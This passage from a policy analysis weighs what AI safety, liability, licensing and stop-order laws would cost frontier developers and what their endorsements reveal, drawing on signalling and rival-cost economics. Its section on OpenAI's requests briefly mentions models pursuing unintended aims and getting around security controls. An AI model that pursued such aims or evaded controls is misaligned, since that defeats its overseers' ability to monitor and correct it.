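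OpenAI testified in favour of the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team argued against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", and a spokesperson, Jamie Radice, said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while keeping the technology available to people and businesses in Illinois, PPC Land reported. The wish for consistent rules explains why the bill accepted compliance with European, federal or other states' rules, but not why it included a liability shield, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act already set similar publication rules without one. In OpenAI's favour, a spokesperson also said the company wanted enforcement with penalties similar to those in California and New York. These would have made the bill more binding, but fines of a few million dollars are a poor substitute for damages after a billion-dollar disaster.

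Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of US state and local government relations, told Munis that transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The word "all" slightly overstates the bill's protection, because reckless developers would still have been liable. Anthropic also lobbied behind the scenes to change or kill the bill, according to Gizmodo. The bill would have given Anthropic the same protection as OpenAI, so a scorer should give Anthropic credit for opposing it.

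The credit should be modest, though, because the bill was unlikely to pass with the shield intact. Cunningham himself wrote in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) lists four committee deadlines and no committee vote. On 22 May the bill went back to the Assignments Committee, which usually means a bill has stalled. Illinois enacted the audit law, SB 315, instead.

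Anthropic backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which combined public safety plans and incident reports with liability for developers whose models cause a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. The cost of the liability clause to Anthropic depends on how many children use its models. Anthropic has restricted its own chatbot to adults, while ChatGPT has many teenage users, so the clause would probably cost OpenAI more. Anthropic would still have some exposure through companies that build products for children on its models.

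### Federal liability bills

The main federal proposal on general AI liability is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective design, inadequate warnings or broken express warranties. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue too. The bill is not limited to frontier models or to catastrophes.

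This makes its cost easier to estimate than SB 1047's. Disasters that kill a hundred people are very rare, but harm to individual users already leads to litigation. In August 2025, for instance, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT sued OpenAI. A scorer could use the number of claims and the size of settlements, with much less guessing about the chance of harm. The added cost is the difference between what those claims would cost under the act and under existing state law, where courts are still deciding whether a chatbot counts as a product.

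None of the five developers appears to have taken a public position on the AI LEAD Act, so their positions count as unknown. An endorsement would be expensive for any company with a large consumer chatbot, and most expensive for OpenAI. A scorer should treat the narrower bills mentioned earlier, on hacking by AI agents, the same way.

A similar bill considered by the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act*, would shift liability to a company that deploys an AI system if the company substantially changes the system or intentionally misuses it. Clauses like this lower the developer's share in the formula, sometimes by a lot, because many harms occur in products that other companies have built on a model. Scorers therefore need to check who pays under a liability bill as well as how much.

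Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, another federal proposal to reduce liability, was introduced in June 2025. It would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their systems, provided the developer publishes certain documents about the model. Like SB 3444, it exchanges legal protection for publication, but it covers everyday professional mistakes rather than mass casualties. Endorsing it could also have a negative cost.

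### Whether liability makes AI safer

Opponents of liability argue that it punishes companies for failing to meet standards nobody has written. Meta made this complaint about SB 1047, and it has some merit. A developer can't look up how much testing for bioweapons risk is enough, and a jury would be judging its choices after a disaster, when every missed warning looks obvious. Fear of that judgment could lead a company to delay useful products, stop releasing open models, or avoid writing down its doubts about safety in case a plaintiff finds them.

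Supporters reply that courts have always had to judge new technologies before formal standards existed, and that a company can defend itself by showing that it did what careful competitors do. But comparing companies with their competitors works badly if the whole industry is careless. Supporters also point out that developers know far more than legislators about which precautions work, and that liability lets developers choose them. This argument for liability over detailed rules is the strongest in Anthropic's July letter.

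Liability also comes too late for the victims. Its supporters answer that the prospect of paying damages changes behaviour in advance, but this is much less true of the disasters SB 1047 was about than of harms the developer could afford to pay for. Courts could partly correct for this by awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, as Weil has proposed. Mandatory insurance would also help, if insurers were willing to sell it. For harms too large for the developer or its insurer to pay for, prevention has to come from duties that apply beforehand, such as audits and release bans.

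The deterrent also depends on what the company believes. Anthropic presented this as an advantage, since sceptics of catastrophic risk could choose not to guard against it "at their own peril", but their choice puts other people in peril too. A company that puts the yearly chance of a $5 billion judgment at one in a million would value that risk at $5,000 a year and see almost any safety spending as wasteful. It could also endorse a catastrophe liability law and think it was giving up nothing. Amodei told Newsom that serious misuse could become possible in as little as one to three years, so by his own account Anthropic was willing to accept a real cost. A scorer estimating the cost of a developer's position on liability should look for the developer's own estimate of the risk and report it next to an outside one.

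## Licensing, stop orders and the federal bills

Licences and stop orders can both keep a dangerous model off the market, but they put the burden of proof on different parties. Under licensing, a developer must satisfy a public authority that a model is safe enough before releasing it. Under a stop-order law, the developer may release the model unless the government shows that it is dangerous. Doubt about a model's safety therefore counts against release under licensing and in favour of it under a stop-order law, which matters a great deal for frontier models because nobody can yet measure their risks well.

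The United States does not license frontier models. According to the policy-news site Legis1, Executive Order 14409, issued on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary testing framework and states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Several federal proposals would go further, but none of the main ones would clearly create a licence.

### How licensing works

Under a typical licensing scheme, a developer would apply by sending the authority its test results and a description of its safeguards. The authority would review them, and might run its own tests or ask for more evidence. It would then approve the release, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, such as limiting access to vetted customers. After release, the authority could revoke the licence if the developer broke the conditions or if a new danger was discovered.

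The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply this procedure to auditors instead of models. An organisation seeking to assess the largest developers would send the Commerce Department a plan describing its benchmarks and methods. The department could license the organisation only after finding it independent of the AI industry and every part of its plan adequate. The department would have to revoke the licence if models the organisation had verified turned out to be poorly protected, unless the organisation had caught the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

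A licence application for a model would probably cost a developer little, since most of the contents would come from tests it already runs. Most of the cost would come from waiting for approval. Firm X, the invented company, earns $20 million a week from each new model. If an authority took eight weeks to review its yearly release and customers did not wait, the firm would lose $160 million, nearly three times what law B's audits and delay cost it.

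Only the weeks in which a finished model sits idle count as delay. A developer could apply for a license while still building the product around the model, and some developers may already hold models back for government testing. Executive Order 14409 lets them share a model with the government up to 30 days before release, according to the government-technology news site MeriTalk. If Firm X already waited those 30 days, a 30-day licensing review would add no delay, while a 90-day review would add 60 days and cost about $170 million.

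The length of the review is therefore the most important number in a licensing bill. A scorer should check whether the bill sets a deadline, without which the cost has no upper limit, and whether a missed deadline leads to automatic approval, which caps the cost. A scorer should also check whether every major update needs fresh approval, because a company that updates its models monthly would wait far more often than one that releases a model once a year.

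Licensing can also benefit developers. If every competitor has to wait, a developer is less likely to lose customers during its review, although foreign companies and developers below the threshold might be exempt. Smaller rivals might not be able to afford months without revenue. Licensing could therefore cost large developers less than the delay alone would, which would make their support for it weaker evidence of sacrifice.

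The proposals closest to licensing come from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Their 2023 legislative framework called for a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Requiring a test is not quite the same as requiring a pass, but developers would still have to wait for the tests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a licensing agency to senators in 2023, but in May 2025 he told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

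### How a stop order differs

A stop order costs a developer nothing until someone uses it. Suppose Firm X faces a 2% chance each year of an order that halts its model for eight weeks. The expected cost is $3.2 million a year, a fiftieth of the cost of an eight-week licensing review. But an actual order would cost at least as much as the review. The firm would lose $160 million in profit and might permanently lose some customers, because companies that have built products on the model would need a replacement the day it went offline.

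Supporters of licensing can reasonably object that a stop order may come too late, because it cannot undo an attack or recall model weights that people have already downloaded. It also works only if the government learns of the danger in time, so audits and incident reports matter much more in a law that relies on stop orders. Opponents reply that a review would delay every model, including safe ones, and that government reviewers may be no better than developers at spotting dangerous models.

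### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and a second advanced model for about 18 days. The Commerce Department lifted the export-control restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic then redeployed both models, Legis1 reports. Export controls limit what American companies may supply to foreign customers, and the department can impose them without asking a judge. The government used them to halt a frontier model within weeks of an executive order that disclaimed any licensing power, and without a law written for frontier AI.

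Neither Anthropic nor the government seems to have published an estimate of what the halt cost, but Anthropic's revenue gives a rough ceiling. In February the company put its annual run rate at $14 billion, or about $690 million over 18 days. Customers could presumably still use older Claude models, so the real loss was probably a fraction of that. If a tenth of sales disappeared, the loss was $69 million, and if half did, it was $345 million. These figures overstate the loss by counting revenue rather than profit, but they are based on February sales, which Anthropic had probably well exceeded by June. The suspension therefore probably cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

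Anthropic has also said that government actions were harming it irreparably. Legis1 reports this alongside a separate dispute over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, so the statement can't show how much harm the June halt caused.

The suspension changes the baseline for scoring stop-order laws. Since June 2026, developers have known that the government can already halt models with rules written for another purpose, so a formal stop order would not be an entirely new burden. A law that creates one may add a risk, but it may also replace a less predictable one.

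The replacement can even save a developer money. Suppose Firm X thinks there is a 10% chance each year of an 18-day halt like Anthropic's. At $20 million a week, each halt would cost $51 million, or $5.1 million a year on average. A new law ends that risk but creates a 1% chance each year of a 19-week halt, which would cost $380 million, or $3.8 million a year on average. Firm X saves an average of $1.3 million a year, but its worst case is more than seven times as bad. These probabilities are guesses, and Anthropic probably thinks another halt is more likely than its competitors do.

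### Four federal texts compared

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is a discussion draft dated 2 June by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The FRONTIER Act came from the same two members in July. OpenAI asked Congress in September to adopt a list of requirements, and Anthropic's draft bill became public in October.

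| Text | Who may stop a model | On what proof | Who audits | State laws overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | No emergency power; a court can order compliance | A violation of the act | Federally licensed assessors, twice a year | Laws specifically on model development, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce, without a court | An imminent catastrophic risk | A yearly compliance auditor, plus federally licensed assessors for the largest developers | Laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
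| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A near-term danger of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of losses above $1 billion | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Some laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |
| OpenAI's request | Not specified | Alignment evaluations before deployment, with no stated pass mark | Independent assessors using common protocols | None named |

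The Great American AI Act has no stop order in its frontier provisions. The attorney general could ask a court to order a developer to comply with the act, for example by publishing a missing framework. But a developer that had filed every document and hired its assessors could keep a dangerous model on the market. An assessor that decided a developer's breach of the audit rules posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have seven days to tell the attorney general.

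The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is much stronger, and it works in stages:

1. The Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary finds that there is no time.
2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
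3. The Secretary can then issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days and is renewable if the Secretary makes a new finding each time.

Until a final order exists, courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. Once there is a final order, a federal court in Washington can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but the order normally stays in force during the lawsuit. The two stages could last 135 days without a renewal, which is where the 19 weeks in Firm X's example come from. The first 45 days, before the firm could bring an ordinary legal challenge, would cost it about $130 million.

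An order could cover training and internal use as well as public release. Unless it stated otherwise, it would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not relaunch the same system under a new name. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could face up to 10 years in prison. These penalties would be much harder to treat as a cost of doing business than the Illinois audit fines.

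Anthropic's draft uses the same thresholds for damage and casualties but requires a judge to rule. According to Baker Botts, outside evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk, the same deadline assessors have under the FRONTIER Act. The firm's summary doesn't include a time limit for the court. If the judge ruled within a day, the two bills would work quite similarly in an emergency, but a month of hearings would leave the model running during the most dangerous period.

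The word "imminent" may limit the FRONTIER Act less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A developer would argue for a narrower reading, and a court might agree. Until someone tests the wording, a scorer should treat the chance of an order as quite uncertain.

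Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would limit other federal action. Under the FRONTIER Act, no official, including the President, could restrict a model for presenting an imminent catastrophic risk except through an emergency order. This would protect developers from improvised halts, but the government could still restrict a model on other grounds, possibly including ordinary export controls. Baker Botts describes Anthropic's version as barring all other federal agencies from suspending a model. After what happened in June, that clause would be worth more to Anthropic than to its competitors, so it belongs in the gains term of Anthropic's cost formula.

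### Audits in the federal bills

The audit rules are probably the largest predictable cost in both House texts. Under the FRONTIER Act, a "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own framework. This duty closely follows the Illinois audit. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed assessor to judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate.

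That second judgement is the outside standard missing from the Illinois act. The assessor would ask whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The test is vague, and a developer that expects its model to help cure diseases could use it to defend quite a lot of risk.

Assessors would report at least every six months, to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it would respond to any recommendations, and the assessor would have seven days after that to state whether the response was adequate. The bill does not itself require developers to follow every recommendation, but the department would write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. The department, which could halt the developer's model, would also have a written record of any refusal.

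The earlier guess for the Illinois audit was 20,000 hours, costing $3 million to $10 million. If each six-monthly assessment took that long, a very large developer would pay $6 million to $20 million a year for them, on top of the compliance audit. Skipping the assessments would no longer be cheaper, because the maximum fine of $1 million applies to each day of a violation. A developer that went a year without an assessor could be fined $365 million.

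The Great American AI Act would extend the stricter kind of audit to every frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million. It would also let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation recover its costs by charging fees to developers and assessors. The draft authorises $100 million a year for the centre. If five developers alone covered that sum, each would pay $20 million, but this is an upper limit because Congress would presumably provide some of the money. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, an industry critic objected to an "aggressive auditing regime". The objection is understandable, because the state laws in force at the time required no audits.

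In September, OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act's audits, the first time it had supported a federal mandate for third-party assessment, CBS News reported. How much credit OpenAI earns depends on which audits it meant. The compliance audit would add little, because the company will be audited in Illinois from 2028 anyway. The licensed assessment would add a new standard and most of the new expense.

OpenAI's list of requests could go further than either audit. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the list includes stronger cybersecurity, monitoring for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, and mandatory alignment evaluations that a model must pass before deployment. The list does not specify who would run the evaluations or decide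 the results.

Depending on that missing detail, the gate could cost Firm X anywhere from nothing to the $160 million of an eight-week review. If OpenAI graded its own models against its own standard, the gate might add no cost, because the company already runs alignment tests before release. If an independent assessor graded them, the cost would be the assessor's fee and perhaps a few weeks of delay. If a federal agency had to approve the result, the gate would be a licence. A scorer should give OpenAI some credit for asking for a duty that applies before release, but can't assign a cost until the company endorses a text that specifies who grades the models, against what standard, and whether an agency must approve the result.

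### Preemption as an offset

Federal preemption saves a developer money only to the extent that the federal law does not bring back the same duties. Suppose Firm X spends $1 million a year on two state disclosure laws and $5 million on a state audit. A federal law replaces them with one set of disclosures at $0.5 million and the same $5 million audit, and adds licensed assessments costing $13 million. The firm's annual spending rises by $12.5 million, from $6 million to $18.5 million. Without preemption, the firm would also keep paying for the state disclosures and the increase would be $13.5 million, so preemption saves it $1 million a year, assuming that one audit would satisfy both governments.

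The larger gain comes from blocking laws that states have not passed yet. If Firm X sees a one-in-five chance that a large state will require tests that delay its yearly release by two weeks, the expected cost is $8 million a year. A federal law that blocks such rules would remove this cost, reducing the added cost from $12.5 million to $4.5 million. A scorer's estimate of the gain therefore depends mainly on a very uncertain forecast of state politics.

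The House bills differ in how much state law they would block. The Great American AI Act would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. That covers more than catastrophic risk, but it would not affect general laws, common-law claims or rules on what happens once a model is deployed. It would expire after three years, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. The FRONTIER Act covers a narrower range of subjects but has no expiry date. It would block state rules on catastrophic risk that require developers to get outside certification or approval before release, so a state could not set up its own licensing system.

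Developers could still face ordinary lawsuits under either bill. The FRONTIER Act doesn't list liability among the subjects it bars states from regulating, so a state could probably still pass a law making developers pay for catastrophes. The Act would also leave states free to protect children from chatbots and to regulate how businesses use AI. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and enforce the federal rules, which would restore some of the influence states lose.

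Preemption would also begin before many of the duties did. Both bills give developers a year after enactment to publish a federal framework, but neither delays the clause that overrides state law, so a developer could spend up to a year free of state framework rules without yet having to meet the federal ones. However, a court might decide that older laws such as SB 53 survive the FRONTIER Act, because it bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations".

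### Anthropic's June statement and October draft

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) stated that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate." It proposed that federal law preempt state law only in a few areas, such as evaluator licensing and closely related reporting duties, and that courts resolve any ambiguity in the states' favour. Under the proposal, complying with federal rules would not give a developer immunity or a safe harbour from state claims.

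Four months later, Anthropic was circulating a draft that would override certain state laws, including some in force in California. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, a company spokesperson said the proposal "grants the federal government the ability to block or deter dangerous deployments". The spokesperson also cited the proposal's duties on testing, transparency, independent evaluation and security. In the quoted explanation, the spokesperson defends the bill's strength but does not directly address why it should override state laws.

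The two positions are consistent if the draft counts as a strong federal law. The June framework already accepted some preemption, and the October draft covers subjects close to those the framework listed. But the draft is weaker in at least one respect. In June, Anthropic wanted governments to be able to block models posing a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", with penalties tied to global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The October draft requires a near-term risk and a judge's approval. Overriding state laws is harder to justify in exchange for a power the government could seldom use.

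Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, but also "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. The clearest reason to agree with him is that a stop order would need a judge. A defender could answer that a court is a sensible check on officials who might halt a model for political reasons, which Anthropic had reason to worry about in 2026. But the check still lowers the expected cost to Anthropic. A scorer should therefore credit the company for proposing a real stop order and subtract the value of the preemption and the bar on other agencies.

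### What advocacy groups asked for

On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and several individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders with their minimum conditions for a federal law. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they asked for government safety standards that bind companies, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that lets states set stricter rules. The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act.

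Both House texts meet the demand for audits and partly meet the demand for government standards. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, although developers would still set their own risk thresholds. Both fail the third demand because they would stop states from adding stricter rules on the subjects they cover. Anthropic's draft provides for independent evaluation and would also override some state laws.

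The groups did not ask for licensing or stop orders, so the FRONTIER Act goes beyond their minimum on emergency powers, but it falls short of that minimum on state authority. A company that supported the bill's stop order but wanted to remove its preemption clause would accept a higher cost than one that supported the whole bill. None of the five developers appears to have taken that position.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

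No general federal law on frontier AI appears to have passed by December 2026. The Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft in June, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Its frontier provisions then became the basis of the FRONTIER Act, which *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes as part of the same broader framework. Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July with five co-sponsors. By early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action beyond the bill's referral to two House committees.

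Anthropic's draft was still private on 5 November, with no sponsor named. In a post on federal legislation at the end of that month, its chief executive did not back any particular bill. OpenAI's request had not become a bill either, though its list overlaps with provisions already before Congress.

In September 2026, Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a Senate bill, the only proposal with a chance of passing by the end of the year. The bill was still unpublished, but Cruz said it covered catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. The market-news service Newsquawk later relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold.

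The dispute was reportedly over whether the law should only require companies to disclose risks or should also let the Commerce Department seek continuing injunctions. The second-hand account does not make clear which side Anthropic took. If the company was holding out for stronger powers, it deserves credit for risking a bill it could easily have accepted. If it was resisting them, the episode counts against its public support for blocking dangerous models. A scorer should record the dispute as unresolved until the company or the senators publish their positions.

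The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce a bill, but they often change the text first. OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act's audits therefore applies to the July 2026 version, and the company would need to restate its position if a new bill had a different standard for assessors or a broader preemption clause.

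## What a costly or cheap endorsement reveals about motive

A law's cost to a developer shows how much the developer would give up if the law passed. Fairly demanding conditions must hold before we can also infer from a company's support for an expensive law that the company cares about safety and will probably act carefully even where no law applies. Scorecard readers often make this inference, and economists have studied inferences of this kind since the 1970s.

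### Spence's signalling model

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer can judge applicants whose ability it can't observe. Their own claims are useless because everyone would claim to be able. A qualification can help only if able applicants need less time, effort or money to obtain it than others do. If everyone needs the same amount, everyone makes the same choice and the employer learns nothing.

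Spence's numerical example has two groups of workers, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group ½. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a threshold amount of education, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers don't get the education if 1 > 2 − *y\**, and the more productive ones do if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. At a threshold of 0.8 everyone gets the education, and at 2.5 nobody does, so in both cases the employer can't tell the groups apart.

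Endorsements can work the same way. Suppose a reputation for taking safety seriously is worth $30 million a year to a developer (an invented figure), because it makes hiring easier and reassures customers. Suppose also that the developer's endorsement decides whether a law passes. A developer committed to safety already does much of what the law requires, while an uncommitted one does little of it.

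| Law | Yearly cost to a committed developer | Yearly cost to an uncommitted developer | Who endorses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | $0.5M | $3M | Both |
| Audit against an outside standard | $10M | $55M | Only the committed developer |
| Eight-week licensing review | $160M | $160M | Neither |

An observer can tell the two developers apart only by their positions on the audit law. Disclosure costs so little that even the uncommitted developer would endorse it just to improve its reputation. The licensing review delays careful and careless companies equally, so refusing to endorse it isn't evidence of carelessness.

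The table also shows that added cost is an incomplete measure of credit. Endorsing the audit law costs the committed developer only $10 million, but the endorsement is informative because the same law would cost an uncommitted company $55 million. The first figure measures how much the developer sacrificed, but a scorer needs both to judge what kind of company it is. A developer with a high baseline may therefore deserve little credit for sacrifice and still be sending a real signal.

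SB 53 belongs in the disclosure row for most large developers, since compliance probably costs them less than $1 million a year. If reputation were the only other consideration, all five should have endorsed it, but only Anthropic did so before the legislature voted. Endorsing a law must have drawbacks that compliance estimates leave out, such as annoying industry allies or encouraging other states to go further. Anthropic probably faced some of these, so its compliance costs understate the burden of its endorsement.

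Spence was writing about markets with many applicants who appear too rarely to build reputations. The large AI developers are few and return to the legislature every year, so an observer can also check whether they kept earlier promises. But the employers in Spence's model eventually learn how productive a worker is and correct their beliefs about what a qualification means. People outside an AI company rarely get such feedback and could misread endorsements for years.

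### Supporting a law that hurts competitors more

A company can gain from a law that costs it money if the law costs its competitors enough. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells cheaply until its competitors give up. A firm that raises its rivals' costs doesn't have to lose money first or drive anyone out, because rivals with higher costs sell less straight away, which lets the firm raise its price or sell more. A mandatory product standard can shut out rivals and cost the firm that backs it almost nothing.

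Two invented developers, Firm Y and Firm Z, sell the same kind of AI subscription. The yearly price in dollars is 90 minus the total number of subscriptions they sell, in millions, and each firm chooses how many to sell given what the other is selling. At first, an extra subscription costs nothing to supply, so each firm sells 30 million at $30 and earns $900 million a year. A law then adds a cost to every subscription, but Firm Y pays less than Firm Z because it has already built most of the required safeguards.

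| | No law | Law adds $3 for Y and $9 for Z | Law adds $3 for Y and $5 for Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $30 | $34 | $32.67 |
| Firm Y's profit | $900M | $961M | $880M |
| Firm Z's profit | $900M | $625M | $765M |

Under the $9 version, Firm Y sells 31 million subscriptions and spends $93 million a year on compliance. It could truthfully quote that figure to a scorer even though its profit rises by $61 million. Under the $5 version, its profit falls by $20 million. In this market, Firm Y gains only if the law raises its rival's cost per subscription by more than twice as much as its own.

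Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, used the same kind of market to explain why some companies adopt a cleaner technology before any law requires it. In his model, a government would require the technology if it were cheap, but doesn't know the cost and leans against regulating. The firm that is better at using the technology would gain from a requirement whether the cost was low or high, so the government has no reason to believe its claim that the cost is low. The firm therefore adopts the technology voluntarily, at a loss, to show that it is affordable. The government then requires it of everyone, and the firm recovers the loss at its competitor's expense.

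The signal can also mislead the government. If firms care enough about future profits, a firm for which the technology is expensive will sometimes adopt it too, and the government may pass a rule that does more harm than good.

A company that adopts safety practices voluntarily, tells legislators they are affordable and then supports a law requiring them, as Anthropic did with SB 53, could be sincere or could be following Denicolò's strategy. This sequence alone doesn't show which, so anyone scoring AI developers also has to ask whether the law burdens competitors enough to make the strategy profitable.

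Denicolò gives two real examples. In the early 1990s the oil company Arco supported stricter gasoline rules in California that its trade association strongly opposed. Arco had already developed a cleaner gasoline and asked the state to base the standard on it. In the 1980s DuPont left an alliance of companies that made chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and lobbied for tighter limits on them. It held patents on the substitutes. Both companies had a commercial reason to break with their industry associations, even though doing so looks brave.

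Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* is the best-known account of alliances between groups that support the same law for different reasons. Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, had reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s. He expected industry to welcome his efforts to remove costly ones, but found that companies sometimes feared he would succeed. He compared them to bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally and gain when the law closes bars on Sundays. Baptists support the same law on moral grounds.

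A selfish supporter doesn't make a law bad, and the Baptists may well be right about Sunday closing. But motive helps predict what the supporter will do next. A bootlegger who favours closing bars would presumably oppose raids on illegal stills. A scorer can test a developer similarly by checking whether it also supports rules that burden its own business more than its competitors'.

### Companies that supported climate regulation

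Political scientists have studied the same question in climate policy, where there are many more companies to compare. Kennard, in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, examined lobbying on a 2009 bill to cap American greenhouse gas emissions, which the House passed and the Senate did not. She argued that low-cost companies support regulation to win customers from high-cost ones, but only if their cost advantage is large. She tested this by using companies' locations to estimate how much the bill would cost them. Companies whose competitors faced high costs were significantly more likely to lobby for the bill.

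In the aluminium industry, for example, Alcoa was one of the bill's most vocal supporters and had secured long-term contracts for hydroelectric power covering nearly 70% of its smelting. Its competitor Noranda, which bought electricity from a utility that generated almost all of it from coal, lobbied against the bill and publicly threatened to move to Mexico.

Companies can also change sides when they learn what a rule costs. Xcel Energy and other utilities opposed a renewable energy requirement in Colorado in 2004. After voters approved it, Xcel found that it could comply easily while competitors with older gas plants struggled. It then joined the successful campaign for a stricter requirement in 2007.

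OpenAI's move from opposing SB 1047 to supporting audits in 2026 can be read in a similar way. OpenAI says it changed its position on several bills because AI models improved rapidly. It may also have learned that state safety laws were cheap to comply with. Both explanations fit the dates, and OpenAI hasn't published compliance costs that could help an outsider choose between them.

Pressure for regulation can influence a company's endorsement, as well as relative cost. In *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, Meckling (2015) argued that a company's strategy depends on how much of this pressure it perceives and on whether a policy would help or hurt it. A company that expects to lose from regulation but thinks some is coming has reason to hedge by backing a version it can tolerate. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group that advocates AI regulation, thinks AI companies are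 now in this position. She argues that public fear of AI has made it untenable for them to oppose every rule, so their next best move is "to place yourself in the driver's seat".

If Kak is right, an endorsement is evidence of public pressure as well as the company's beliefs. Support given under pressure may also fade when the pressure does, so endorsements from periods when regulation was unpopular are more informative. For this reason, Anthropic's and OpenAI's support for audits in 2026, after a series of alarming incidents, should count for somewhat less than the same support would have in 2024.

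### Whether AI safety laws work this way

The theory of raising rivals' costs fits most frontier AI laws poorly, because they exempt the small rivals that would suffer most. In Salop and Scheffman's model, a dominant firm gains by raising the costs of many small competitors. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so they add to Google's costs but not to a start-up's.

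The effect on a rival also depends on whether a law raises the cost of each sale or adds a fixed cost. The law in the two-firm example added to the cost of every subscription, so Firm Z sold fewer of them. Writing a framework or hiring an auditor costs roughly the same however many customers a company has. If an audit cost Firm Y $5 million a year and Firm Z $15 million, neither would change its price or sales. Firm Y would be $5 million worse off unless the expense drove Firm Z out of business, and an extra $15 million is very unlikely to do that to any of the five developers.

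Fixed costs can keep newcomers out of a market. In Denicolò's second example, a rule costs an established firm and a potential newcomer the same amount, but the established firm gains because the newcomer can no longer recover its investment and stays out. But SB 53's main duties apply to a newcomer only after its revenue passes $500 million, when compliance costs of a few million dollars a year should no longer threaten its survival.

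Some provisions do burden certain competitors much more than others. SB 1047 would have been hardest on Meta, which released its models' weights. If companies had chosen their positions to hurt competitors, the developers that kept their weights private should have supported the bill, but OpenAI and Google opposed it and Anthropic stayed neutral. Their own compliance costs, or objections to the bill itself, evidently mattered more.

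Anthropic supports Illinois SB 3261, whose clause on liability for harm to children would probably cost OpenAI more than Anthropic. Anthropic's concern for children may still be sincere, but a scorer should give the clause little weight as evidence of sacrifice.

The test can also work in a developer's favour, as in two cases where rivalry is a poor explanation for the endorsement. Elon Musk supported SB 1047 although it would have required more new work from xAI than from Anthropic or OpenAI. OpenAI supports SB 1119, a law on children's use of companion chatbots that costs it more than it costs competitors with few young users.

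### Support that comes too late or after amendment

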